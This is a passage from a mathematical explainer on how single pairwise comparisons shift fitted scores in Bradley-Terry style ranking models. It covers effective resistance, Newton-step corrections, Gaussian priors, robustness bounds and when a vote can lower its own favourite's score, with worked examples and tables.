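We can find the change in each score by fixing B at zero and deleting its row and column, which leaves only the diagonal entries 2.1 and 2.4. A's score rises by 0.222/2.1 = 0.106 and C's falls by 0.222/2.4 = 0.093. If the scores must sum to zero, we subtract the average of the three changes, 0.004, from each of them. The table also shows the changes when A is the reference item.

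| Convention | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Change in s_AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to zero | +0.101 | −0.004 | −0.097 | +0.198 |
| B fixed at zero | +0.106 | 0 | −0.093 | +0.198 |
| A fixed at zero | 0 | −0.106 | −0.198 | +0.198 |

Only the change in the score difference is the same under every convention. All three rows describe the same fitted model, although B's score falls slightly in the first, does not change in the second and falls noticeably in the third. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, fix one chatbot's score at zero when they apply influence functions to leaderboards. The choice of which chatbot to fix does not affect their estimates of whether one chatbot will overtake another, because they compute those estimates from the difference between the two chatbots'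 scores.

### A more surprising win can move its gap less

Compare this with adding another win for A over B. The model gives A a 0.7 chance, so the residual is 0.3, and this win is more surprising than a win over C. But ten comparisons already tie A directly to B, and the resistance between them is only 0.476. The win raises s_AB by

0.3 × 0.476 = 0.143,

which is less than the 0.198 that the less surprising win adds to s_AC.

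When two items are linked only by their comparisons with each other, the fitted gap between their scores is the logarithm of wins divided by losses, here log(7/3). Its derivative with respect to the number of wins is 1/7, or about 0.143, which matches the method's result.

A buyer choosing which pair to have labelled can compare the expected absolute change in each pair's score gap, 2p(1 − p) × R_ab. This is 0.31 for A and C and 0.20 for each of the other two pairs. A new label for A and C should therefore change that pair's gap the most, even though the model already predicts a stronger preference for A over C than it does in either of the other pairs.

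Additional routes between A and C reduce the effect. Suppose a fourth item, D, has the same record as B, losing to A in 7 of 10 comparisons and beating C in 6 of 10. The predicted chance that A beats C stays at 0.778, but there are now two equal routes between them. By the parallel rule, the resistance halves to 0.446, which halves the effect to 0.099.

### Resistance and uncertainty

Effective resistance also measures statistical uncertainty. For large, well-connected networks, Han and colleagues proved that the error in an estimated score gap is approximately normal with variance R_ab. The first-order effect of a new win is therefore the residual times the squared standard error of the gap. In the example, the standard error of s_AC is roughly √0.893 = 0.94, although a normal approximation is crude with only 20 comparisons. The new win moves the gap by about a fifth of this standard error.

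Since the residual is below 1, a gap with a standard error of 0.1 can't shift by more than 0.01 to first order, however surprising the result of the added comparison. A gap can shift a lot only if the existing data left it uncertain.

When each pair meets at most once and the network is well connected, the resistance between two items depends mostly on how many comparisons each has. According to Han and colleagues' bounds, it is close to 1/d_a + 1/d_b when every edge has weight 1, where d_a and d_b are the two items' comparison counts. For evenly matched items, each edge has weight 0.25, so the resistance is four times as large. Between a player with 50 games and one with 200, it would be about 4 × (1/50 + 1/200) = 0.1. Oyarhoseini and colleagues similarly approximate the variance of a model's score by the reciprocal of the model's total edge weight.

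The shortcut fails when items are compared only with those close to them. If each pair of neighbours among 101 chess players on a ladder has played ten even games, and nobody has played anyone else, the resistance is 0.4 between neighbours but 40 between the top and bottom players. One game between those two would shift their gap by an estimated 20 points, far more than a refit would produce. A few longer-range games prevent this. Chen shows that if each of n items in a line is compared with items up to roughly √n places away, the gap between distant items is nearly as easy to estimate as the gap between near ones. For 10,000 items, that means about 100 places.

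An edge's weight times its resistance is its leverage, the share of the information about a gap that comes from the pair's own comparisons. For A and B in the example, it is 2.1 × 0.476 = 1, because no other route connects them. The leverages of all the edges in a connected network of n items sum to n − 1. One version of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between chatbot answers, has 136,000 comparisons of 53 models, according to Fang and colleagues, so the average comparison has a leverage of 52/136,000, or about 0.0004. For an even match with that leverage, one more win would widen the gap by about 0.0008.

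### Disconnected groups

If no chain of comparisons connects a to b, their effective resistance is infinite. The Laplacian then has one flat direction for each group of connected items. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) points out that the analyst needs one constraint per group. These constraints make the matrix invertible, but they set each group's level by convention and add no evidence about the gap between groups.

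The pseudo-inverse can hide this problem. If an item D has never been compared with anything and the analyst applies the pseudo-inverse to A, B, C and D together, the calculation returns a spurious resistance of 0.258 between A and D, lower than the genuine 0.476 between A and B. This happens because the pseudo-inverse ignores every flat direction, including the one in which D moves relative to the rest. The analyst should therefore check that the network is connected before computing the inverse.

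Some preference datasets consist almost entirely of separate groups. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements used to train chatbots, as having 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so each response appears in one comparison on average. Giving each response its own score is useless for such data. If the responses instead share a scoring function, the network does not need to be connected, because comparisons on one prompt then constrain the scores on another.

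### Items that have never lost

An undefeated item has no finite score, even in a connected network. If A has beaten B in all ten comparisons, s_AB grows without limit during fitting while the edge weight 10 × p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero. *Efficient Computation of Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (Newman, 2023) proposes a fitting algorithm that gives such an item infinite strength in a single step. Zermelo's classical algorithm would need infinitely many steps, so in practice it stops at a large, arbitrary score.

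The influence formula then gives meaningless numbers. If the program stops at s_AB = 15, the formula predicts that another win for A would widen the gap by 0.1, which looks plausible, but that a first win for B would reduce it by about 327,000. Refitting the model on the resulting 10-to-1 record gives a gap of log(10) ≈ 2.3.

You can check Ford's condition for a finite fit by drawing an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. The data pass if you can get from every item to every other by following the arrows. If the data fail, Wu and colleagues suggest analysing the groups separately.

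### How a Gaussian prior repairs both failures

In the spring picture, a Gaussian prior with variance v adds a spring of stiffness 1/v between each bead and a fixed point at zero. These springs connect every pair of items through that point, so the resistance between any two items is finite. Fageot and colleagues note that an item that has never been compared stays at zero.

With v = 1, the undefeated A scores 2.13 points above B if those two are the only items. To first order, another win for A widens the gap by 0.07 and a first loss narrows it by 0.62. The effect can now also be calculated for D, which has never been compared. If D beats A in the original three-item example, the resistance between them is 1.51 and the residual is 0.62, so D's score rises relative to A's by an estimated 0.94, of which 0.62 is D's own rise.

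These figures depend heavily on v. With v = 10, D's score would rise by an estimated six points or more. D has no comparisons of its own, so the prior alone determines how far its score moves per unit of pull. A first-order estimate is also least reliable here, because the new comparison adds far more curvature than the prior does.

The prior also changes estimates for items that the data already connect. In the three-item example, setting v = 1 shrinks the score gap s_AC from 1.25 to 0.87. The resistance between A and C falls from 0.893 to 0.594, but the smaller gap makes a win for A less expected, which raises the residual from 0.222 to 0.295. These two changes largely cancel, so the estimated effect of "A beats C" falls by only 12%.

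Large disconnected groups cause a more serious problem. Suppose two chess leagues have 1,000 players each and have never played each other. With v = 1, the prior treats every player's score as an independent draw around zero, so the difference between the leagues' average scores has a standard error of only √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.045. The model therefore assigns a high probability to the leagues being about equally strong, without any games between them, and the first game will hardly change that. This kind of prior is appropriate only if that assumption is reasonable.

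Newman prefers a logistic prior, which also makes every fit finite and is equivalent to giving each player one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an average opponent. The spring it adds has stiffness 2q(1 − q), where q is the player's chance of beating the average opponent. This spring weakens at extreme scores, while the Gaussian spring has constant stiffness.

### The procedure and its cost

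1. Count the wins in each direction for every compared pair. Check that the arrows from winners to losers connect every item to every other. If they don't, add a prior or analyse the groups separately.
2. Fit the scores until the gradient of the total loss is close to zero.
3. Compute p for every compared pair and set its edge weight to n_ab × p(1 − p). For graded comparisons, replace p(1 − p) with the predicted variance of the grade.
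4. Build the Laplacian. With a Gaussian prior, add 1/v to each diagonal entry. Without a prior, delete the row and column of one reference item.
5. Solve Hu = g_ab for the pair of interest. If a or b is the reference item, leave out its entry in g_ab and set its entry in u to zero. The difference u_a − u_b is the effective resistance.
6. Multiply u by 1 − p for an added win of a, or by −p for an added win of b. The result lists the estimated change in every score.
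7. Without a prior, subtract the average change if the scores are to sum to zero. Report the changes in score differences, and name the constraint beside any change in a single score.

Each step of Newton's method takes time proportional to n³ for n items, while each pass of Newman's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of comparisons. Fang and colleagues warn that Newman's algorithm may diverge if it updates all the scores at once and the network is nearly bipartite, meaning that the items can be split into two sets so that almost every edge links items in different sets. The chain of A, B and C is bipartite, with B in one set and A and C in the other. Updating one score at a time avoids the problem.

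For a few thousand items, the analyst can invert the Hessian once, which also takes time proportional to n³. The resistance of any pair is then the sum of the two items' diagonal entries in the inverse minus twice the entry in one item's row and the other's column, so scoring every possible comparison takes very little extra time. As n grows, memory becomes the limit before time does. A full inverse for the 21,200 videos in the YouTube dataset that Fang and colleagues list takes about 3.6 gigabytes, and one for the 797,000 nodes of EdNet, a log of students' answers to questions, would take about 5 terabytes.

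Larger networks need methods that never write out the inverse. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *PEERS*, factorise the Laplacian into sparse triangular matrices and compute the resistance of every edge exactly. Their program took 18.8 seconds for a circuit with a million nodes. Circuits suit this approach because removing relatively few nodes splits them into separate parts. Comparison networks with randomly chosen pairs are harder to split, so their triangular factors fill up with non-zero entries.

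Iterative solvers suit those networks better. In *Theoretically and Practically Efficient Resistance Distance Computation on Large Graphs*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate the resistance of one pair by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a normalised version of the network's matrix. The number of multiplications grows with the square root of the condition number, which is small for well-mixed networks and large for networks with bottlenecks. Their method ran about 5 times faster than power iteration on social networks and about 100 times faster on road networks, where long chains slow power iteration.

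## Moving from an infinitesimal weight to one whole comparison

The influence function is the slope of the fitted scores at weight 0, but a whole comparison has weight 1. The first-order estimate multiplies the slope by 1, which would be exact only if the slope stayed constant between those weights. It changes for two reasons. As the weight grows, the model assigns the reported winner a higher probability, so the residual shrinks. The new comparison also constrains the difference between the scores of a and b more tightly.

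Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, describe influence as a linear extrapolation from an infinitesimal weight. In their experiments, this estimate usually understated the effect of removing groups of training examples. They note that it tends to overstate the effect of adding data.

### The one-step Newton estimate

A better estimate keeps the curvature that the first-order derivation dropped. Newton's method replaces a smooth function with the quadratic that has the same gradient and Hessian at the current point, then jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. Here the function is the total loss with the new comparison at full weight, and the starting point is the old fit θ*. The old loss has zero gradient at θ*, so the gradient of the new loss is −(1 − p) × g_ab. If the scores are linear in the parameters, the new Hessian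 is

H + w × g_ab g_abᵀ, with w = p(1 − p).

One Newton step therefore changes the parameters by

Δθ = (1 − p) × (H + w g_ab g_abᵀ)⁻¹ g_ab.

This seems to require a new matrix inverse for every candidate comparison. The Sherman-Morrison identity avoids that, because the comparison changes H only by a multiple of one vector times its own transpose. With R = g_abᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab, the effective resistance, the identity is

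(H + w g_ab g_abᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − w × H⁻¹ g_ab g_abᵀ H⁻¹ / (1 + wR).

Multiplying both sides by g_ab turns the last term into wR / (1 + wR) times H⁻¹ g_ab, which leaves

(H + w g_ab g_abᵀ)⁻¹ g_ab = H⁻¹ g_ab / (1 + wR).

The one-step Newton estimate is thus the first-order estimate divided by 1 + wR:

change in s_ab ≈ (1 − p) × R / (1 + wR).

In the spring picture, the new comparison adds a spring of stiffness w between a and b. By the parallel rule, this lowers the resistance between them from R to R / (1 + wR). The correction also divides the estimated change in every other score by 1 + wR, so all the changes shrink in proportion and keep their signs.

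For a graded comparison, the residual is r − Φ′(s_ab) and w is Φ″(s_ab), the predicted variance of the grade. Raising the grade of an existing comparison adds no curvature, so the first-order and Newton estimates are equal.

### Checking the estimates against refits

In the three-item example, A beat B in 7 of 10 comparisons and B beat C in 6 of 10. For the new judgement "A beats C", the residual is 0.222, R is 0.893 and w is 0.173. The divisor of 1.154 lowers the estimated change in s_AC from 0.198 to 0.172.

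This chain is simple enough to refit almost by hand. Let q be the residual of the new comparison after the refit. The gradient is zero again only if the predicted number of wins rises by q on each link, so A's probability of beating B becomes 0.7 + q/10 and B's probability of beating C becomes 0.6 + q/10. These two probabilities determine s_AC, which in turn determines q, so q must be 0.193. The score difference s_AC rises from 1.253 to 1.428, an increase of 0.175.

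The table compares the estimates with refits for this judgement and several others. The rows with item D use a Gaussian prior of variance v, because nobody has compared D with anything. The last row is for the ladder of 101 chess players.

| Added judgement | Gap | First-order estimate | Newton estimate | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C | s_AC | 0.198 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| C beats A | s_AC | −0.694 | −0.602 | −0.571 |
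| A beats C, with ten times the data | s_AC | 0.0198 | 0.0195 | 0.0196 |
| A beats B | s_AB | 0.143 | 0.130 | 0.134 |
| D beats A, v = 1 | s_DA | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| D beats A, v = 10 | s_DA | 9.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Top player beats bottom player | top minus bottom | 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The first-order estimate is too large in every row, and the error is largest where the existing data constrain the gap least. For D, with v = 10, the first-order estimate is about four times too large, while the Newton estimate is within a few percent of the refit. On the ladder, the Newton estimate is about a third too low, but still far closer to the refit than the first-order estimate of 20.

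The Newton estimate can err in either direction because it assumes that the residual falls linearly as the gap changes. When a favourite wins, the residual falls more and more slowly, so the refit changes the gap by more than the estimate. When an underdog wins, the residual falls faster as the match becomes more even, so the refit usually changes the gap by less. In the chain, the older comparisons add to both errors because they resist further change less as a gap widens and more as it narrows.

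One Newton step can still fail badly if the curvature changes a lot along the way. In the earlier example of an undefeated item whose fit stopped at s_AB = 15, refitting after B's first win lowers the gap by 12.7. The influence function estimates a fall of about 327,000, and the Newton step only reduces that estimate to about 297,000, because both calculations use the tiny curvature at s_AB = 15.

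### Deleting a comparison

Deletion removes curvature, so the sign in the divisor changes. If a won the comparison, the estimated effect of deleting it is

change in s_ab ≈ −(1 − p) × R / (1 − wR).

For a comparison already in the data, wR is its leverage. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct influence estimates for logistic regression by dividing them by 1 − leverage. They credit Pregibon with observing in 1981 that one Newton step predicts the effect of deleting a case remarkably well.

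In the example, each of the ten comparisons between A and B has a leverage of 0.1. Deleting one of A's wins lowers s_AB by 0.143 to first order, by 0.159 with the correction, and by log(7/6) = 0.154 in the refit. Deleting one of B's three wins raises s_AB by 0.333 to first order, by 0.370 with the correction, and by 0.405 in the refit. Even the corrected estimate is too small in this case because the deletion removes a third of B's wins.

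The divisor reaches zero when the leverage is 1. This happens, for example, when a single graded comparison is the only link between two groups of items and the model has no prior. That comparison alone determines the gap between the groups, so deleting it leaves the gap undetermined. The first-order estimate remains finite, so an analyst who computed only that estimate would miss the problem.

If someone corrects a verdict by changing one of B's three wins to a win for A, the pull is exactly 1 and the loss gains no curvature, so both methods estimate a rise of 0.476. A refit on the resulting 8-to-2 record gives 0.539. Both estimates are too low, so the rule that first-order estimates are too large for added comparisons does not apply to corrected ones.

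Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the deletion formula on logistic regressions for images, text and sound, using fixed features from pretrained networks for most datasets. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted the models. First-order estimates typically underestimated the actual effect, while sums of the corrected single-example estimates were close to it. These sums still ignore interactions, and comparisons in a group can hide one another's effect. This matters for searches like the one in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025).

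### When the first-order estimate is good enough

The relative difference between the two estimates for an added comparison is wR. Since w is never more than 0.25 for binary data, the difference is at most R/4. R is also the squared standard error of the gap, so the difference is below 1% when that standard error is below 0.2, and below 9% when it is below 0.6. The difference is usually small in a ranking with thousands of votes per item, but usually not for an item that has just joined.

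With more data, each comparison moves the scores less, and the relative error in the estimate of that movement also shrinks. In the example, using ten times as much data cut the first-order error from 13% of the true change to 1.4%. The absolute errors of both estimates fell by a factor of roughly 100.

The same rate appears in a more general result. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) analysed logistic regression with n examples and d Gaussian features, where d is much smaller than √n. They proved that when one typical example is deleted, the Newton estimate's error scales as d/n² and the gap between the Newton and influence-function estimates scales as d^1.5/n², up to logarithmic factors. The Newton estimate is therefore more accurate by a factor of about √d, or roughly 10 for 100 features. The theorem does not directly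 cover a league table, where each comparison involves only two of the parameters.

Earlier guarantees for the Newton estimate required the loss to have some minimum curvature everywhere. Logistic losses without regularisation don't meet this condition, because their curvature shrinks as the scores grow. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee needs enough curvature only near the end of the Newton step, provided the Hessian changes little along the step. For the undefeated item above, the Hessian changes too much.

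Models with many features need the correction most. The leverages in an unregularised linear model sum to the number of independent features, so with 4,096 features and 15,000 comparisons, the average leverage is up to 0.27. For a comparison with that leverage, the first-order estimate is 27% above the Newton estimate when adding a second copy and 27% below it when deleting the comparison. Regularisation lowers the leverages. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins varied the strength of regularisation on 1,800 images of dogs and fish with 2,048 features, and the first-order estimates became accurate only when it was strong.

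The correction requires no extra computation if the analyst has already computed R. A search for the comparisons that most affect one chosen quantity q requires more, because a single solve of Hu = ∇q gives every candidate's first-order effect on q but not its resistance. Finding a candidate's resistance takes a separate solve or the full inverse.

A practical compromise is to screen all candidates with the first-order estimate, apply the Newton correction to a shortlist, and refit for the few that matter. The shortlist should be long because the correction can change the ranking. For an even match with R = 4, the estimated change in its own gap is 2.0 to first order and 1.0 after the correction. For an upset with p = 0.1 and R = 2, the estimates are 1.8 and 1.5, so the correction moves the upset ahead of the even match.

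### Following the weight from 0 to 1

The exact change is the sum of all the infinitesimal changes along the way. Let t be the weight of the new comparison. At each t, refit the model and write p_t for a's predicted chance of winning and R_t for the effective resistance, including the curvature of the new comparison at weight t. Then

change in s_ab = ∫ (1 − p_t) × R_t dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

For "A beats C", the slope is 0.198 at weight 0, 0.174 at weight 0.5 and 0.156 at weight 1. Simpson's rule gives an average slope of (0.198 + 4 × 0.174 + 0.156)/6 = 0.175, which matches the change found by refitting. The integral saves no computing time, because finding the slope at weight 1 requires the refit. It is useful because it shows that a whole comparison has an effect of the same sign as a tiny weight, provided the slope doesn't change sign in between.

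Bareilles and colleagues use this integral to prove their Theorem 3. Both factors are non-negative at every weight, so the total change cannot be negative. The argument requires one continuous path of minima from the old fit to the new one. To guarantee such a path, they assume that each comparison's loss is convex in the parameters and that the regularisation term is strongly convex on every bounded region. Linear scores with the Bradley-Terry loss and a Gaussian prior meet both conditions.

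The theorem, called global pairwise monotonicity, also covers many changes at once. Adding any number of top-grade comparisons that favour a over b will not lower the score difference s_ab. If the loss allows it, the same holds for raising the grades of existing comparisons between the two items. The proof works by making the changes one at a time and joining the paths.

The argument also works for the three-item example, which has no prior, because once the analyst fixes one score, the existing data give a unique finite fit, and an extra win keeps it finite at every weight. But with a non-convex loss, the minimum that the path follows can disappear before the weight reaches 1, and the refit may then settle at a different minimum with a smaller s_ab.

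### Which graded comparisons raise the gap

The same path determines the direction of a graded comparison below the top of the scale. Its slope at weight t is

ds_ab/dt = (r − Φ′(s_ab)) × R_t,

where s_ab is the gap at that weight. If the reported grade equals the expected one, the slope is zero at the start and the fit never moves. If the grade is higher, the gap widens. It can't widen past the point where the model would expect exactly r, because the slope is zero there. The sign of the whole change therefore depends only on whether the grade was above or below expectation under the old fit.

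Fageot and colleagues stated this fixed-point result in 2023 for pairs that nobody had compared before. Their proposition applies the inequality to the whole list of scores, but the scores sum to zero under their prior, so they cannot all rise together. The inequality has to apply to the score difference instead. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) states it that way and also allows repeated comparisons.

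In the earlier example with a uniform root law, a leads b by 2. The expected grade at gap s is coth(s) − 1/s, where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, which gives 0.537 at s = 2. A report of 0.3 in a's favour is below this, so it reduces the lead. With R = 0.5, the first-order estimate of the reduction is 0.119 and the Newton estimate is 0.109.

Further reports of 0.3 would keep moving the gap towards 0.95, where the expected grade is 0.3, but would never put b ahead. A user who means "a is slightly better" would probably accept the smaller lead, since a lead of 2 overstates that opinion, but a user who thinks of the report as a vote for a may be surprised. Fageot and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in their 2025 paper on monotonicity by counting an added comparison as favouring a only if it has the maximum grade.

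*The Benefits of Diversity* extends the result to ratings of single items. Its model treats a rating as a graded comparison between the item and a fictitious item whose score is a neutral threshold learned from the data. A new rating raises the item's score relative to the threshold only if the rating exceeds the model's prediction. A mildly positive rating can therefore lower the score of an item that the model already places far above the threshold.

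### How far one comparison can move the scores

A Gaussian prior limits the effect of a comparison even when the first-order estimate is unreliable. With one free score per item and prior variance v, the total loss has a curvature of at least 1/v in every direction. A function with that much curvature has its minimum within a distance of v times the length of its gradient, measured from any starting point. At the old fit, the gradient of the new loss is −(1 − p) × g_ab, and g_ab has length √2 because its only non-zero entries are 1 and −1. Hence

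length of the change in all scores ≤ √2 × v × (1 − p) < √2 × v.

This bound applies to the refit itself, whatever the other comparisons are. When D beats A with v = 1, the refit moves the list of scores by a distance of 0.53. The bound is 0.88 if it includes the actual residual of 0.62, and 1.41 if it doesn't.

The published bound, 4√2 × v for grades between −1 and 1, is four times as large. On other scales, this bound is multiplied by the highest possible grade. Fageot and colleagues call this kind of guarantee Lipschitz resilience, meaning that the scores change by at most a constant times the number of edited comparisons.

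That factor of four is the product of two factors of two. One comes from the scale. They code a win as 1 and a loss as −1, which halves the scores and lets the residual approach 2 instead of 1. The other comes from a lemma whose bound on the distance to the minimum is twice as large as it needs to be. Tightening the lemma lowers their limit for grades between −1 and 1 from 5.7 to 2.8 when the variance is 1. Their theorem also covers deleted and altered comparisons. In the usual binary model, switching a verdict has a pull of 1, so √2 × v is also a valid limit for that change.

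If scores come from features, with a Gaussian prior of variance v on each weight, one added comparison can move the feature weights by at most v × (1 − p) times the length of x_a − x_b. An item's score can move by at most that distance times the length of its feature vector. A comparison involving an item with unusually large features can therefore shift scores much more than a typical comparison can. Fageot and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for comparisons and ratings together.

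None of these bounds holds if people can report arbitrarily large grades, because the residual then has no upper limit. Under a Gaussian root law with variance 1, the loss is quadratic, so one Newton step gives the exact answer:

change in s_ab = (r − s_ab) × R / (1 + R).

Suppose s_ab = 1 and R = 0.5. A report of 1 leaves the gap unchanged, but a report of 100 entered by mistake widens it by 33. Fageot and colleagues proved in 2023 that neither this model nor their Poisson model, whose grades are unbounded whole numbers, is Lipschitz-resilient. In the Poisson model, the expected grade grows roughly exponentially with the gap, so a huge report shifts the gap less, but the shift can still be arbitrarily large.

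## Checking which scores rise: the difference, the single score or the probability

A win for a over b raises the score difference s_ab, but it can also lower a's own score, because the difference grows if both scores fall and b's falls further. Someone who votes for a video probably expects its score to rise, but whether it does depends on how the model computes its scores.

### A vote that lowers its own favourite

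In their 2025 paper on monotonicity, Fageot and colleagues give an example with a linear score function and two features. Item a has the features (1, 0), b has (2, 0) and c has (0, 1). Suppose the items are chatbot answers and the two features count jokes and tables, so a contains one joke, b two jokes and c one table. There are no earlier data, and each feature weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, so every score starts at zero.

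A reader now judges that a is better than b. The difference in features is (−1, 0), so only the weight on jokes, θ₁, can move, and s_ab = −θ₁. The refit minimises

θ₁²/2 − log σ(−θ₁),

whose slope is zero when θ₁ = −σ(θ₁). The solution is θ₁ = −0.40.

| Item | Features | Score before | Score after "a beats b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0 | −0.40 |
| b | (2, 0) | 0 | −0.80 |
| c | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

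The gap s_ab has risen from 0 to 0.40, but a now ranks below c, an item the reader never mentioned. The approximations lead to the same conclusion, with a first-order estimate of −0.5 for a's score and a Newton estimate of −0.4.

A linear model can't represent the opinion that one joke is better than either none or two. It can fit the verdict that a beats b only by giving jokes a negative weight, which also lowers a's score because a contains a joke. Repeating the verdict lowers the scores further, and after ten identical verdicts a's score is −1.63 and b's is −3.27. Because b's features are exactly twice a's, a's lead over b, s_ab, equals −s_a whatever the other data contain. Anything that widens that lead therefore lowers a's score by the same amount.

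Someone who favoured a and understood the model would vote against a, because adding "b beats a" would raise a's score to 0.40 and put a above c. Fageot and colleagues warn that this kind of model behaviour may lead people to report tactical preferences instead of their true ones.

Item a's score depends partly on convention, as it did in the league tables. Subtracting (1, 0) from every item's features changes no score difference, but a's score then stays at zero while c's rises by 0.40. Under either convention, s_ac falls by 0.40. Anyone who checks whether a's score rises should therefore also compare it with the scores of the items that nobody compared.

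### The condition for a single score

To find the effect on a's own score, we set q = s_a in the influence formula:

ds_a/dε = (1 − p) × ∇s_aᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab.

The residual is positive, so a small extra weight on "a beats b" doesn't lower a's score, to first order, exactly when

∇s_aᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab ≥ 0.

Since g_ab = ∇s_a − ∇s_b, the condition becomes K_aa ≥ K_ab, where K_ij = ∇s_iᵀ H⁻¹ ∇s_j. By the same reasoning, b's score doesn't rise if K_bb ≥ K_ab. Raising the grade of an existing comparison gives the same two conditions, because it changes only the pull in front of the formula.

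K is roughly the covariance matrix of the fitted scores, just as R_ab is roughly the variance of a gap. The condition K_aa ≥ K_ab fails when the correlation between the two scores exceeds the standard error of a's score divided by that of b's. This means a's score can fall only if the scores are positively correlated and b's is less certain. In the joke example, K_aa = 1, K_ab = 2 and K_bb = 4, so the correlation is 1 and b's standard error is twice a's.

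A win for a may lower a's score or raise b's, but it can't do both. If it did, K_ab would exceed both K_aa and K_bb, making R_ab = K_aa − 2K_ab + K_bb negative, which is impossible when the Hessian is positive definite.

Individual-score monotonicity requires both conditions for every pair of items, so each diagonal entry of K must be at least as large as every other entry in its row. This property is called max-diagonal dominance. Bareilles and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that it is sufficient for individual-score monotonicity when the grades of existing comparisons increase slightly.

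### Why one free score per item is enough

When each item has its own score and a Gaussian prior, K is H⁻¹, and H is the network's Laplacian with 1/v added to each diagonal entry. Every off-diagonal entry of H is zero or negative, and H is strictly diagonally dominant, meaning each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. It follows that an added comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's.

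Without a prior, the maximum principle ensures that no score rises more than a's or falls more than b's. With the prior, diagonal dominance shrinks the change in every other item's score further towards zero, so the principle still holds. The changes also sum to zero and are not all zero, so a's score rises and b's falls.

Fageot and colleagues also give a proof based on a random walk. The walk starts at b. At each item, it either moves along an edge, with probability proportional to the edge's weight, or stops, with probability proportional to 1/v. The ratio K_ab/K_aa is the probability that the walk reaches a before it stops, so it cannot exceed 1. For example, suppose there are only two items, A and B, each has beaten the other twice, and v = 1. The edge between them has weight 1, so a walk from B has a 50% chance of reaching A. The matrix K has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere. To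 first order, another win for A raises its score by 0.17 and lowers B's by the same amount.

Fageot and colleagues proved in 2023 that a's score strictly rises when the grade of one of its comparisons rises. Their proof also works for other priors that treat the items independently and have a strongly convex negative logarithm. It extends to models without a prior if scores may be infinite. The theorem allowed at most one comparison per pair, and the 2025 paper removed that restriction.

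These results hold for a comparison added at full weight as well as one added at a tiny weight, because H keeps the same pattern of signs as the weight grows from 0 to 1, even though the edge weights change.

### Why language models probably fail the test

A language model uses the same parameters for every possible response to a prompt, and K has one row and one column for each response. The number of possible responses, and therefore the size of K, grows exponentially with response length. Max-diagonal dominance is already a demanding condition for ordinary large matrices, and Bareilles and colleagues conclude that it is highly unlikely to hold for any language model trained on comparisons.

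Some pairs almost certainly violate the condition, but this argument doesn't establish how many. Whether a given pair does depends only on K_aa, K_bb and K_ab. Two unrelated responses probably have a small K_ab, so the preferred one's score should rise. Two drafts that share most of their wording may have a large K_ab. The preferred draft's score can then fall if the rejected draft depends more strongly on the shared parameters. Preference datasets often contain such pairs because developers commonly sample both responses from the same model.

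### Features that keep the guarantee

Can a model generalise to items that nobody has compared and still guarantee that a vote for a helps a? Fageot and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can, if the features meet certain conditions. They call a set of features "good" if K_aa ≥ K_ab for every pair, whatever comparisons the data contain. Checking this directly would mean checking every possible comparison network, so they also define a narrower class, diffusion embeddings, which is easier to recognise. (An embedding is a list of features.)

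Let X be the matrix of inner products between the items' feature lists, so that X_ab = x_a·x_b. The features are a diffusion embedding if, for every λ > 0, the inverse of X + λI has no positive entries off the diagonal and a positive sum in every row. The Hessian of a model with free scores has the same sign pattern. Adding λI ensures that the inverse exists even if there are fewer features than items. Adding a comparison network to this inverse preserves its sign pattern, so the random-walk argument applies here too. The features in the joke example are not a diffusion embedding, because the inverse's row for b has a negative sum whenever λ is below 1.

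The name "diffusion" comes from heat flow. Each score is like an item's temperature. A win for a over b pumps heat from b to a, existing comparisons conduct heat between items, and the prior lets heat leak into surroundings at temperature zero. Item a ends up warmer than before, however the conductors are arranged. Diffusion features act like additional conductors between similar items. No arrangement of ordinary conductors could reproduce the features of the joke example, where cooling b also cools a.

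Category features are the most useful case. Suppose each video's score is the score of its channel plus a remainder of its own:

s_a = (score of a's channel) + t × (remainder of a).

The constant t sets how far the scores of videos on the same channel can differ. Fageot and colleagues prove that these features are a diffusion embedding for any t, including zero. This example uses t = 1, a prior variance of 1 for every channel and remainder, and no earlier data. If a beats a video b from another channel, the refit raises a's score by 0.52 and lowers b's by the same amount. It also raises the score of every other, uncompared video on a's channel by 0.26. If a instead beats a video on its own channel, a's score rises by 0.34, the other video's falls by the same amount, and the channel's score does not change.

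The prior can also encode similarity. The model in the 2025 paper allows an extra penalty proportional to (s_a − s_d)² for similar items, which adds a spring between them in the earlier picture. The guarantee still holds with any set of such springs, provided each item has its own free score. If an uncompared item d is tied only to a, by a spring as stiff as the prior's, d's score rises half as much as a's.

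### What the guarantee costs

Good features are limited in how they can record amounts. Two items have good features exactly when their feature lists are identical or x_a·x_b is no larger than the squared length of either list. With a single feature and no similarity springs, the feature can take at most one positive value and one negative value, besides zero. A yes-or-no feature therefore qualifies, but a count of jokes or words usually doesn't, because it takes several positive values.

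Diffusion features also cannot represent two items as opposites, only as alike or unrelated, because every entry of X must be zero or positive.

Combining acceptable features can also break the guarantee. In a counterexample by Fageot and colleagues, which we can restate in terms of video tags, the first video has the tag "maths", the second has "maths" and "music", and the third has "music". Either tag would be a good feature on its own. People have graded each pair once on a Gaussian scale, and each tag's weight has a prior variance of 1. If someone raises the grade of the first video over the second by 1, the scores change as follows:

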